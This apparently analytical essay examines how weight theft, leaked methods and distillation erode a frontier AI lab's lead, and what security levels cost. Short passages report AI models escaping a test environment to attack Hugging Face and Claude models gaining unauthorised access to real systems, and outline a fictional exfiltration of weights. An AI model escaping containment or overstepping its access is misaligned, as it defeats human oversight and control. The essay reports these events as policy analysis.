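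A follower that kept pace before a theft may well slow down afterwards, because it has less left to copy. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a follower that advances through both its own research and knowledge that spreads from the leader. The spread of knowledge closes about a tenth of the remaining capability gap each month, so it contributes less as the gap shrinks. In the paper's example, a follower six months behind at first gets 81% of its progress from the leader's knowledge.

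Gan uses the model to study pauses, but the same equation can describe a theft. In a rough simulation with Gan's numbers, a theft that cuts the gap from six months to one also slows the follower's monthly progress to a little over a third of its previous rate. The gap grows back to about four months after half a year and about five after a full year. Without the theft, it would have stayed close to six. Gan's numbers are illustrative and describe a future in which AI already does much of the research, so the simulation is a better guide to the shape of the recovery than to its length.

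### What the thief does not get

*Certified Safe* (2024) calls access to a model's weights "functionally equivalent to having trained the model oneself". This is roughly true of the model's capabilities on the day of the theft. RAND, quoted in *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), more carefully said that the weights could let a thief use the full model at a tiny fraction of the training cost "in some (though not all) cases".

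A developer that has trained a model also knows how to train the next one. Banerjee argues in *Why Steal Model Weights?* that the weights reveal the model's architecture but little else about how its makers built it. They don't contain the training data, the practice tasks for reinforcement learning or the record of failed experiments. Banerjee notes an exception if the lab trained the model on its own internal documents, because a thief might then be able to get some of the lab's secrets by asking the model.

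Even running the model could be difficult without its code. In the forum discussion *How useful could stolen AI model weights be without knowing the architecture*, one participant guessed that reconstructing an unknown design from a list of numbers could take anywhere from many person-months to millions of person-years, depending on how many new ideas it contained. Outsiders had to do a fair amount of work to run Google's open model Gemma properly, even though they had a paper describing it and a faulty version of the code. But the same participant thought that anyone able to steal the weights could very likely steal part of the code too, and Banerjee makes the same point about training methods. Thieves might therefore get much more than the weights, and the two weeks in the example are only a guess.

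The thief also needs chips to run the model. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) considers a future in which training compute stops growing at about GPT-4's level while the compute used to run models grows a hundredfold. In that future, a thief would save the cost of training but still have to pay to run the model. Running it at anything like the scale of today's leading models would cost much more than training it did.

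In 2025, Anthropic spent roughly seven times as much on running models for customers as Zhipu spent on all its compute, going by Zhipu's half-year figures. Zhipu therefore could not have served a stolen Claude to as many people as Anthropic did. A hacking unit with a few hundred users would need far fewer chips, so a shortage of compute would limit it much less.

Unlike a customer buying answers through an API, whoever holds the weights can read the model's full reasoning and see the probability it gives to every possible next word, and the developer can't cut off their access. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion piece, warns that Chinese developers could distil a stolen model into smaller and cheaper ones. They would have to generate the training answers on their own chips, but no defence against distillation would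 stop them. This is one reason a follower might do better than in the first case in the table.

### Released and unreleased models

Stealing a model saves a follower only the time it would otherwise have needed to get an equally good one. *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that in July 2026 observers widely saw open-weight models as three to six months behind OpenAI's closed ones. Anyone who stole a model that had already been on sale for some months could soon have downloaded something similar. Banerjee doubts that stolen weights would fetch a high price while open-weight models are only a couple of months behind.

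A stolen model is worth more if it is unreleased, because nobody outside the lab has anything like it. Anthropic's staff had Claude Mythos Preview for months before the public got the slightly weaker Fable 5. A thief who copied Mythos Preview at the start of that period and needed a month to get it running would have had the stronger model before the public had Fable 5. By 23 October 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro had matched Fable 5 on one index.

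| Date of the imagined theft | Model running | Time gained over Kimi K3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| 24 February, when staff got the model | 24 March | 7 months |
| 9 June, when the public got Fable 5 | 9 July | 3.5 months |

Stealing the model on the first of these dates would have gained twice as much time as stealing it on the second. The comparison again treats the two Anthropic models as equally capable. It also leaves out that followers could buy answers from Fable 5 once it was on sale, so a late theft would have gained even less time.

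According to Banerjee and The Cipher Brief, the most valuable target would be an unreleased model that speeds up AI research, because the thief could use it to build better models. In that case, the months the thief gained would not simply fade as they do in the table.

A thief who published the weights online would erase the lead over every follower with enough chips, including domestic rivals that would never steal the weights themselves. Banerjee thinks a government is unlikely to do this, because revealing the theft would hurt it diplomatically. The owner could also prove that the model was its own, for example by training it in advance to react to a secret passphrase.

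### The theft in *AI 2027*

The most detailed public account of such a theft is fictional. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) describes a race between two invented companies, OpenBrain in the United States and DeepCent in China. In mid-2026 China has about 12% of the world's AI compute, and DeepCent is about six months behind. Chinese spies already steal training methods regularly. They believe they can also steal a set of weights, but perhaps only once, because OpenBrain would notice and tighten its security.

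This gives China a reason to wait for a better model, though OpenBrain's defences may improve first. China skips Agent-1 and steals its successor, Agent-2, in February 2027, when OpenBrain is using it for its own research and has not released it. Russia tries to steal the same model and fails, partly because it has waited too long.

In the story, the attackers use an insider's credentials to take control of about 25 servers. Each server sends out about 4% of the weights, in pieces small enough to avoid a large jump in network traffic. The active part of the operation takes less than two hours. A monitoring system flags an unusual transfer, but too late to stop it.

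By August 2027 DeepCent is two months behind. It has put Agent-2 to work and trained it further, but is advancing at only half OpenBrain's pace, mainly because it lacks compute. China has 10% of the world's AI compute, while OpenBrain alone has 20%. New chip controls make the gap more likely to grow than to shrink. China considers a second theft, which would gain it much less than the first because DeepCent is only two months behind.

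The scenario's gap grows more slowly than the simple calculation suggests. If DeepCent had been one month behind in February and advanced at half OpenBrain's pace from then on, it would have been four months behind by August, rather than the scenario's two. One likely reason is that a spy keeps sending OpenBrain's methods to China until August. Progress is also speeding up sharply, so a follower only two months behind can still lack much of what the leader has.

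Some of the scenario's details have held up well. CAISI measured Zhipu's GLM-5.2 as six months behind in June 2026, the same gap that *AI 2027* gave DeepCent for mid-2026. The scenario also has OpenBrain reach level 3 on RAND's five-step security scale by then, a level that should stop criminal gangs but not the most capable governments. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) reports that security reviews put both companies at or just below that level in December 2026, though Anthropic disputes the reviews.

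The date of the theft is less certain. AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario, calculated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that events in 2025 had moved at 58 to 66% of the scenario's pace. At 65%, the 22 months between publication and the theft would become 34, moving the theft to early 2028. But a government can steal a model whenever it thinks the model is worth the risk, so the date need not follow the pace of AI progress. Dean, who wrote the scenario's security forecast, polled security professionals and found strong agreement that a state would steal a frontier American model before 2030.

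### Greenblatt's view of the American lead

Ryan Greenblatt argued in *DeepSeek's success isn't much of an update on a smaller US-China gap* that weak security had already limited the value of the American lead. He already expected China to steal the important models if they arrived soon, so he changed his mind less than people who concluded from DeepSeek's releases that China would be closer behind than they had thought when the most powerful AI arrived. He also expected the United States to steal a Chinese company's models if that company took the lead and kept them closed.

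He thinks the danger is greatest in the middle of AI's development. A model that made AI research staff ten times as productive would be easy to steal, but governments might not yet treat stealing it as a top priority. A later model that outperformed human experts in every field would have better protection, but he expects someone would probably steal it anyway. He expects security to be good enough only for models far beyond human ability, partly because AI systems would have helped improve that security.

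If Greenblatt is right, the countries would differ mainly in how much compute they have, how quickly they can adapt a stolen model and how well they use it. He considers compute the most important because the AI systems could speed up the adaptation. He concludes that export controls should cover chips for running models as well as those for training them. He thinks DeepSeek's success still matters, because skilled Chinese engineers would get a stolen model running sooner.

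If Greenblatt is right, ending distillation and keeping methods secret would preserve months of lead only until the first successful theft, after which the lead would have to build up again. His argument depends on his forecast that security will stay weak while models become much more valuable. If security improved sooner than he expects, the lead would be safer, and he says that even small improvements are important.

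### What intruders are known to have taken

No theft of a frontier lab's weights is publicly known. In May 2026, a trader commenting on Manifold's play-money prediction market *Will a major AI lab announce that the weights of one of…* noted that none had been documented at any major lab in the two and a half years since the market opened. The December reports about weak security describe what attackers could do but don't mention a theft. In the known incidents, outsiders obtained things other than weights.

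- In 2023 someone got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and saw details of how the company designs its AI systems, according to The Cipher Brief. This was a leak of methods.
- In April 2026 outsiders gained unauthorised access to Claude Mythos Preview through Mercor, the training-data supplier. Anthropic said they had not taken the weights, according to another comment on the Manifold page. They had been able to use the model, which made this a leak of outputs.
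- In July 2026 researchers at the security firm Hacktron AI used Claude to get into an OpenAI employee's ChatGPT account and then into the company's private code repositories, as described in International Business Times' *Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude to Break Into OpenAI* (2026). They reported the flaws, and OpenAI fixed them and paid a reward of $6,500. A hostile intruder could have learned training methods from the code.

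A fourth incident raised the possibility that a model might copy its own weights to an outside computer, where others could find them. *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) says that OpenAI's own models attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, in July 2026. Perrigo reports that the models had broken out of a closed test environment and that OpenAI's staff didn't notice for several days. There is no public evidence that the models copied their weights. In Metaculus' *Will it be confirmed before 2027 that the "swarm" in the July…*, 14 forecasters put the chance of confirmation at 7%.

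The public insider cases, such as Apple's dispute with OpenAI and the code taken from Google, also concern code, methods and hardware secrets.

The lack of a known theft is limited evidence that none has happened. A government that had stolen a model would probably use it in secret, and the lab might not detect the theft or might not disclose it. A passphrase hidden in the model would help reveal a theft only if the owner could access the thief's copy. The measured gaps do make it unlikely that followers have regularly released stolen models. If thieves took a new model every six months and the follower improved each one at half the leader's pace, the gap would range from one to four months and average 2.5. Most of the 2026 measurements on broad tests were larger.

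### The average loss and the actual loss

The expected loss from theft is the chance of a theft multiplied by the months it would take away:

expected loss per year = yearly chance of theft × (lead − gap after the theft)

If the chance of a theft is 10% a year and a theft cuts the lead to one month, a seven-month lead loses an average of 0.1 × (7 − 1) = 0.6 months a year, and an 18-month lead loses 0.1 × (18 − 1) = 1.7 months. Nobody knows the real chance, so the table also gives results for a much lower and a much higher one.

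| Assumed yearly chance of theft | 7-month lead | 18-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.1 months | 0.3 months |
| 10% | 0.6 months | 1.7 months |
| 30% | 1.8 months | 5.1 months |

Forecasters can't narrow this range much. In May 2026, traders on the Manifold market put the chance that a major lab would announce stolen weights before 2027 at 41%, but there were few of them, and one automated trader estimated 18%. The question covers only thefts by cyberattack that a lab discovers and announces.

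A leader that closes the other channels has more to lose from a theft. If it extended its lead from seven months to 18 by ending distillation, keeping its methods secret and denying its followers chips, a theft that left it one month ahead would erase 17 months of its lead instead of six. The closures would still be worth having, because the lead would be 11 months longer in every year without a theft, but a theft would erase that gain until the lead grew back.

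A longer lead would also take longer to recover. If the follower can only run the stolen model, the leader recovers a six-month loss in six months and a 17-month loss in 17. Adding up the lead still missing in each month gives a total of 18 for the six-month loss and about 145 for the 17-month loss. By this measure, theft does about eight times as much damage to the longer lead, although the expected loss in the table is only about three times as large. Halving the chance of theft therefore helps a leader much more if it has already closed the other channels.

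Average losses don't show how a theft would affect a particular plan. Suppose a leader with a seven-month lead wants to pause for six months, and its followers would need all seven months to catch up. The leader has a 90% chance of getting through the year with its full lead and a 10% chance of a theft that leaves it with one month, which is too short for the pause. Its expected lead is 6.4 months, longer than the pause, but the plan still has a 10% chance of failing. Over five years at the same annual risk, the chance of at least one theft is 41%.

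A theft during a pause would be worse than the timeline suggests. The lead normally grows back because the leader keeps building better models, but a leader that has paused isn't building any. Once the follower is running the stolen model, it has caught up with the leader and can overtake it with its next improvement. If the leader doesn't know about the theft, it may continue the pause, believing it is still months ahead.

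A theft is also unlikely to come at a random time. A thief that expects only one chance has reason to wait for a model worth stealing, as China does in *AI 2027*. The leader may want to stop and check its work once it has built that same model, so the chance of theft could be well above the yearly average just when the leader most needs its lead.

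## What closing the leaks costs the leader

Measures that stop leaks can also slow the lab that adopts them, so what it gains is a difference:

net gain = months preserved − months of progress lost

Estimates of how much security slows a lab are few and rough. In an illustrative calculation, a lab slowed by 5% loses 0.6 months of progress a year. The lead preserved by keeping methods secret would probably offset that loss for at least the first year, but a 20% slowdown would cancel the same gain within 16 months. Basic protections probably slow a lab by less than 5%, though the strictest ones could slow it much more.

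### RAND's five levels

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) draws on interviews with 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. It sets out five levels of protection, each aimed at a stronger class of attacker than the last.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Their resources |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Up to $1,000 and several days |
| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Up to $10,000 and several weeks |
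| 3 | Criminal gangs, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Up to $1 million and several months |
| 4 | Most operations by leading state agencies | Up to $10 million, a year and about 100 people |
| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Up to $1 billion, several years and about 1,000 people |

Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it. Level 3 requires two independent layers of security, level 4 requires four and level 5 requires eight. In 2024 RAND called level 5 "currently not possible", partly because some of the necessary equipment did not exist.

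In July 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended the scale to algorithmic insights. Their 20 experts judged how feasible each of 44 routes for theft or leakage would be for each class of attacker, and how well the proposed defences would work. Only one expert reported expertise in AI research, so their judgements are better evidence about threats than about how much the defences would slow research.

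The defences work mainly by dividing secrets into compartments, each open only to the people who need it. The table lists some of the requirements that the upper three levels would place on staff who work with protected methods.

| | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to secrets | Named compartments, each with its own members and confidentiality agreements | Encryption between compartments, and two people to open the most sensitive material | No one may belong to two of the top compartments |
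| Workplace | No personal devices or removable storage for research | Isolated networks, no outside devices, remote work only from approved places | All work in approved secure facilities |
| Vetting | Screening of new staff and monitoring for unusual behaviour | Reporting of relationships, compulsory holidays, checks on leaving the workspace | Government-style clearance |
| Travel and communication | No sensitive methods sent over insecure channels (from level 2) | Strict rules for foreign travel, review of publications and social media posts | Travel restrictions and possibly housing on site |

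Protecting weights constrains fewer people. At level 3, authorised staff can use the weights only through software that makes copying difficult. At level 4, hardware limits how fast data can leave the servers, and at level 5 authorised staff work under supervision. RAND's experts disagreed about how many people could safely have access. Some wanted no more than a few dozen, while others thought that limit unnecessary or unworkable.

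### Why methods are harder to protect

A lab can keep every copy of its weights on guarded servers, but its researchers take what they know home with them. Methods can also leak in far less data than weights. Dean's figures were two terabytes for a model's weights and one kilobyte for a serious leak of a month's methods.

If a lab capped the data leaving its weight servers at ten gigabytes a day, stealing two terabytes of weights would take 200 days, by which time the lab would probably have a better model. A one-kilobyte description of a method would get out in a fraction of a second. Limits on outgoing data can therefore protect weights but do almost nothing for methods. Even for weights, some of RAND's experts thought the limits would be very effective without hindering legitimate work, while others thought they would be ineffective and would hinder it.

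Giving fewer people access to a lab's secrets reduces the risk of a leak, but the remaining risk can still be large. Dean assumed that about 0.5% of employees with broad access would be passing secrets to a foreign power, roughly the rate among the most important staff of the Manhattan Project. If that risk applied to each employee independently, a lab with 1,000 such employees would have less than a 1% chance of having no spies. With 200 employees the chance would be 37%, and with 100 it would be 61%. Cutting access from 1,000 people to 200 would still leave a 63% chance of at least one spy, and 800 people would have to work without the latest methods.

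### The forecast and the labs' present security

Dean's forecast, published in April 2025, expected security to improve slowly until a theft forced the government to act.

| Year | Weights at leading US labs | Methods at leading US labs |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Level 2, perhaps level 3 at Google | An amateur might succeed |
| 2026 | Level 3 | Still below level 3 |
| 2027 | Level 4 after a theft by China, then level 5 around the end of the year | Staff with access fall to 200, then about 100 |
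| 2028 | | Level 5 |

The later dates assume a top-priority government effort and AI systems that do much of the research and surveillance. In Dean's anonymous workshop polls, security professionals largely agreed that companies would probably need government help to reach level 5. They agreed to some extent that this help would have to be a top national priority and that the work would take more than six months. Many also thought a spy or coerced employee could plausibly remain among 200 closely watched staff. The polls record only informed opinion, and people who attend such workshops may take these threats more seriously than the average engineer.

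So far the labs are slightly behind the timetable for securing weights. In *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Ladish (2024) guessed that most labs were between levels 2 and 3. Ladish had worked on security at Anthropic and now runs Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI capabilities. The reviews that Faisal reported in December 2026 put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3, though Anthropic disputes the reviews. If Ladish's guess and the reviews are both right, the labs have gained less than one level in almost three years.

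The labs' own statements are hard to place on RAND's scale. The 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* promised strong protection against most attackers, but excluded both state programmes that specifically target the company and insiders who could get access to systems that process the weights. The promise therefore fell somewhat short of Level 3, which is supposed to cover insiders.

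OpenAI has disclosed less about its level, but press reports describe some of its measures. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025) relays a Financial Times report that the company had introduced stricter information controls and more staff vetting. The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security* adds that employees can work only on projects they are cleared for, and that internal systems stay offline unless someone approves a connection. Some of these measures belong to level 3 or 4, but a lab reaches a level only when it has no serious gaps elsewhere.

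Level 5 security is still at the planning stage. A task force that includes security staff from the frontier labs published a first draft of the requirements in March 2026. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) aim to make the level available by 2028 or 2029, so that a lab could activate it within six months of deciding to. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, warns that labs will probably automate AI research before then if they continue as they are.

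### How security slows research

*Implications of the AI security gap*, a personal essay by a member of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, describes the likely delays. Researchers would wait for approval to run some experiments or use certain tools, and after a false alarm they might have to wait for someone to unlock their workspace. They would have fewer colleagues to discuss ideas with and would see fewer results from other teams. The essay gives no percentage for the slowdown, but it argues that many people in the field badly underestimate it.

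OpenAI's staff have already experienced some of this. While the company was developing o1, only employees cleared for the project could discuss it in shared offices, according to Maginative's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown*. One person familiar with the rules said, "You either had everything or nothing." OpenAI later refined the system.

Level 5 could also limit how much compute a lab can use at once. The draft by Thiergart and colleagues keeps the weights in enclaves, each inside a single facility. Only tested and approved code may run there, and large transfers between enclaves must travel on encrypted physical media. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this may make it infeasible to train one model across several sites. If a lab would otherwise have used two equal sites, being limited to one would halve the compute for that run, a setback of 2.4 months at g = 30 or 3.1 months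 at g = 15. A lab that planned far enough ahead could build one larger site instead.

A lab that isolates its best model also gives up the revenue from selling access to it. RAND found that labs would need new hardware before they could serve a model to the public at level 5. Thiergart and colleagues expect the lost revenue to matter less as labs get more of a model's value from using it in their own research.

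Ladish guessed that reaching level 5 would take about a third of an AI company's budget. If all that money would otherwise have gone to compute, the lab would have only two thirds as much compute, which is a loss of 1.4 months at g = 30 or 1.8 months at g = 15 under the conversion formula. The lab would lose this time only once, as long as the share spent on security stayed the same and compute kept growing at its old rate. Ladish stressed that the estimate was not well calibrated, and AI budgets have grown so much since 2024 that the share may now be lower.

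An essay by IFP estimates that full-scale level 5 data centres would cost tens of billions of dollars and proposes that the government own them. Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Money may therefore be a smaller obstacle for the largest labs than the years of construction or the effect on daily work.

### Breaking even

If secrecy slows a lab's progress by 5%, the lab makes 11.4 months of progress in a year instead of 12. Secrecy then has to preserve more than 0.6 months of lead over that year to be worthwhile.

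In the earlier example, keeping all new methods secret preserved 3.2 months of lead, or about one month if only 30% of the gain from methods was proprietary. These are one-off gains, but the time the lab loses to the slowdown grows each year. The table shows how long the slowdown would take to cancel each gain.

| Slowdown | Progress lost each year | Cancels a gain of 3.2 months after | Cancels a gain of 1 month after |
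|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.24 months | 13 years | 4 years |
| 5% | 0.6 months | 5 years | 20 months |
| 10% | 1.2 months | 32 months | 10 months |
| 20% | 2.4 months | 16 months | 5 months |

The shorter periods look better than they are because the slowdown begins on the first day, while the gain builds up over six months as the follower's methods go from three months out of date to nine. With a 20% slowdown and a gain of only one month, the lab would lose progress faster than it gained lead, so it would never come out ahead.

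A 5% loss of research productivity would do less harm than a 5% loss of overall progress, because new chips would keep arriving. If methods improve sixfold a year and g is 30, methods account for about half the leader's progress. Slowing only that half by 5% would set the leader back about 0.3 months a year.

Protecting the weights has a similar break-even point. With a seven-month lead and a 10% yearly chance of theft, the expected loss is 0.6 months a year, so a defence that removed the whole risk would break even at a 5% slowdown. If the chance of theft was 30%, it could justify a slowdown of up to 15%. A lab that needs its lead for a planned pause might reasonably accept a larger slowdown than these averages suggest, because a single theft could ruin the plan.

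A lab slowed by security measures loses ground to every rival, including those that would never have stolen anything. If security slowed a lab by 10%, it would lose a two-month lead over its nearest American competitor in 20 months, unless the same measures also held the competitor back.

This helps explain why labs are reluctant to act alone. Google DeepMind's safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), recommends security level 4 for models that can automate much of AI research, but says that the whole field has to adopt it. For some other dangerous capabilities, the framework cites "costs to innovation" as a reason not to recommend a higher level. If every American lab adopted the same measures and slowed equally, none would lose ground to another, but all would lose ground to foreign followers unless the measures preserved more lead time than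 they used up.

### Costs that do not appear as delay

The Apollo essay argues that strict security may slow safety research more than other work. Much of that research involves testing the newest models in unusual ways, which requires broad access to them. Studying a model's internal workings can also produce large amounts of data that might reveal the weights, so a lab might stop researchers from exporting it.

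Security measures can slow the safety research that a leader wants to use its lead for. If they slowed it by 20%, six months' work would take seven and a half months, so the measures would have to preserve an extra month and a half of lead for the lab to do the same amount of safety work.

Secrecy can also keep safety methods from other labs. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, made models more useful and more likely to do what their developers intended, and its inventors published it. A lab that kept such a method secret today might preserve some lead, but its rivals' models would be less safe. Publishing safety research while keeping capability research secret would avoid some of this loss, but it is hard to do with a method like this one, which improves both safety and capability.

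Outside scrutiny would weaken too. At level 5, independent testers would need clearance and a secure facility to work in. Government institutes could probably arrange that more easily than universities or small non-profits. Reviews of publications and social media posts, which begin at level 4, are meant to catch secrets, but a lab could also use them to suppress embarrassing findings. Whistleblower protections, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include from level 2, would reduce that risk only if staff trusted them.

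Some researchers would work elsewhere. Few people choose an AI job expecting to report their relationships or live on site, and a rival with looser rules could offer similar pay. Strict vetting could also exclude foreign researchers who would otherwise stay in the United States. These losses are hard to express in months, but a researcher who leaves because of the rules may bring a competitor the knowledge the rules were meant to protect.

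### The cheaper levels

The case against security is weakest at the lower levels. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that levels 1 and 2 impose little burden and are mostly good practice that most frontier labs may already follow, such as encrypting devices, training staff and sharing sensitive research only with teams that need it. Level 3 is more noticeable, but defence contractors and companies in other regulated industries already work under similar rules. Levels 4 and 5 would change how a lab operates.

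A lab can protect different assets at different levels. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest that a lab might protect its weights at level 4 and its methods at level 2 if it thought the weights were the more likely target. That could make sense, because securing one file on a few servers disrupts less work than controlling what thousands of employees say and write. RAND also thinks that better software for using the weights would let more people work with a model without making it much easier to steal.

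The benefits of the highest security levels are less certain. Some of RAND's experts thought the level 3 measures would be enough against any attacker. Others believed no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by one of the most capable states. If the second group is right, a lab could accept all the burdens of level 5 and still have its weights stolen.

But strict security has benefits besides preserving the lead. Thiergart and colleagues note that defences against foreign states overlap substantially with those against an AI system that tries to sabotage research or copy itself to outside computers. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems after a faulty test set-up let them reach the internet. Better isolation might be worth some delay for that reason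 alone.

IFP argues that a lab or government can prepare for level 5 without slowing AI development by designing the facilities and tools now and applying the strictest rules only when a model warrants them. IFP more recently recommended that US agencies agree on guidelines for protecting weights and test them in a government facility. Preparation still costs money, but waiting could make the protection useless. Dean expected the move from level 3 to level 5 to take about 12 months, even with top-priority government help. If a lab began only after building a model worth stealing, followers three to nine months behind would probably match that model on their own before the lab finished.

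## How AI-run research changes the value of a month

Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did in 2024 and most of 2025, and AI seems to account for a good part of the increase. At twice the pace, a six-month lead covers as much new capability as a 12-month lead did before. A leader that keeps its best research model to itself can pull further ahead even if it stops no other leaks, but a follower that obtains the model also gains some of the extra speed.

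### How a lead widens by itself

AI researchers think of changes, write code to test them, run experiments and decide what to try next. A model that does some of this work helps to build a better model, which can then do more of it. In the most extreme scenario Anthropic describes, according to The Decoder, only compute limits the speed of this cycle. Followers get the same kind of help only from models they can build, download, buy or steal.

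Suppose a leader is six months ahead of a follower and both advance at the same pace. The leader then starts using a new in-house model that doubles its pace, while the follower's pace stays the same.

| Time since the leader sped up | Backward-looking gap | Time the follower needs to reach the leader's present level |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 months | 6 months |
| 6 months | 6 months | 12 months |
| 12 months | 9 months | 18 months |

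After six months, the follower has only just reached the level the leader had when it sped up, so the backward-looking gap is still six months. But the leader could now pause for 12 months before the follower overtook it, provided the follower didn't speed up too. Most public comparisons measure the backward-looking gap, so they would miss this change.

### How much faster Anthropic is moving

Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude could do most of a task from a general instruction while people supervised. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from July's work records and internal messages. Claude investigated how staff and AI carried them out, and a separate copy of Claude rated how automated the work was. None of the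 work was fully autonomous, but Claude was at least a collaborator in over 90% of it.

Claude may overestimate its own contribution. The share of work it leads is also a poor measure of how much it speeds up the lab. If 26% of the work took no time and the rest took as long as before, the lab would be only 1.35 times as fast.

METR measured the speed more directly by spending 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing about 15 employees and examining internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports the main result, that scores on Anthropic's in-house capabilities index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The table converts METR's estimates into the value of a six-month lead.

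| Estimate of the new pace | Progress in a six-month lead, in months at the old pace |
|---|---|
| 1.1 times (lowest alternative analysis) | 6.6 |
| 1.4 times (other developers' models included) | 8.4 |
| 1.9 times (main estimate) | 11.4 |
| 2.9 times (highest alternative analysis) | 17.4 |

These figures describe well-specified tasks, and METR is unsure how closely they reflect wider abilities. IFP notes that outside benchmarking by Epoch AI showed no recent speed-up as of August 2026. Mowshowitz argues that unreleased models explain part of the difference, because including them raised the estimate for Anthropic from about 1.7 to 1.9.

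AI didn't cause all of the acceleration. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* estimates that Claude Mythos Preview scored eight points higher than Opus 4.6, which was released two months earlier, and that a gain of that size would previously have taken about six months. Anthropic said human research had produced the gains it could identify. METR guesses that AI now accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, but thinks other factors probably contributed in late 2025.

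Followers seem to have sped up too. If they had started seven months behind in October 2025 and kept to the old pace while the frontier moved 1.9 times as fast, they would have been about ten months behind by December 2026. Most measurements show a smaller gap. The American frontier as a whole may have accelerated less than Anthropic did, but even at 1.4 times the old pace, the gap would have reached nine months.

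### Whether compute limits the speed-up

Even very fast researchers have to wait for experiments, and experiments need chips. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

With a fixed supply of chips, doubling the labour, including work done by AI, makes software progress only 1.5 times as fast. Making it twice as fast takes 3.5 times the labour.

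*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) gives a higher figure for Anthropic. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Training compute was not growing any faster, so all the extra speed had to come from better methods. Cotra estimates that these must have improved two to three times as fast. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, labour has to rise by the square of that, which is four to nine times. Good ideas also run out sooner at the faster pace, so Cotra roughly estimates that researchers now need a tenfold boost to their labour.

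Anthropic's staff informally report a 12-fold speed-up, but such reports are weak evidence. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* criticized an earlier staff survey because readers didn't know what the question was or how long people had spent answering it. Code counts suggest a smaller speed-up. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026) infers from this that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' output, assuming the code was as good and as concise as before. This is Kwa's personal view, and others at METR dispute it.

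Tadepalli thinks extra chips account for much of what METR attributes to AI. METR is confident that faster growth in *training* compute did not cause the acceleration, but a lab whose researchers suddenly have more ideas to test also has good reason to give them more compute for experiments. After counting that increase, Tadepalli puts AI's share below 50%. The doubling is still real, but it is harder for a follower to copy because the follower would need the chips as well as the model.

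By the same formula, a follower with the leader's research model and equally good staff, but a tenth of the research compute, would improve its methods about a third as fast. It could be slower still if extra labour were useless without chips to test ideas.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year. IFP is more cautious and thinks that even full automation might only keep progress on its present trend, and that data shortages could slow it. Gains in areas such as mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, might also fail to carry over to messier work.

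### What each leak is worth at the faster pace

A stolen research model would close the gap once and also speed up the follower's later progress. Suppose the leader moves at twice the old pace while the follower still moves at the old one, and the follower then steals a model that gives it the equivalent of four times the labour. By Greenblatt's formula, its software progress would roughly double. If software accounts for about half of its overall progress, the follower would go from half the leader's pace to about four fifths.

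The theft might cut the lead from six months to one. Those five months would bring as much progress in capability as ten did before. The leader would then recover more slowly, gaining a fifth of a month each month instead of half a month. This slowdown would be temporary, because the leader would go on to build better research models. A follower without enough chips to run many copies of the stolen model would get less than four times the labour.

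Selling API access to a frontier model gives followers some of the acceleration even if nobody trains on the outputs. A follower can use the model to write its training code, find faults in its experiments and analyse the results. This looks like ordinary programming work, so distillation detectors would probably miss it. A strict ban on particular customers could stop it if the lab could identify them.

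The benefit of faster research also builds up, because a follower keeps the discoveries it makes, whereas new training data from a frontier model mostly replaces the old data. Suppose, as an invented example, that a follower advances 30% faster with the best model on sale and 20% faster with an open-weight one. Cutting off its access to the better model would set it back 1.2 months of progress each year, measured at its pace without any AI help, and the total loss would grow every year. Nobody appears to have published a measurement of the real figure.

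Anthropic's automation figures are weak evidence that access to the newest models could matter more than this. If followers had been limited to six-month-old models, they might have worked in August much as Anthropic did in February, when Claude led almost none of the research. But Anthropic's staff also had those six months to learn to delegate to Claude, so the models alone may not explain the change.

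A leader could deny followers this help by using a new model privately for longer. Staff at Anthropic had Mythos Preview three and a half months before the public got Fable 5. If a private model makes a lab 1.5 times as fast as rivals using public ones, a delay of that length gains the lab about 1.75 months of progress at the rivals' pace. IFP warns that a growing gap between internal and public models could also concentrate economic power, or an advantage in cyber operations, in one company.

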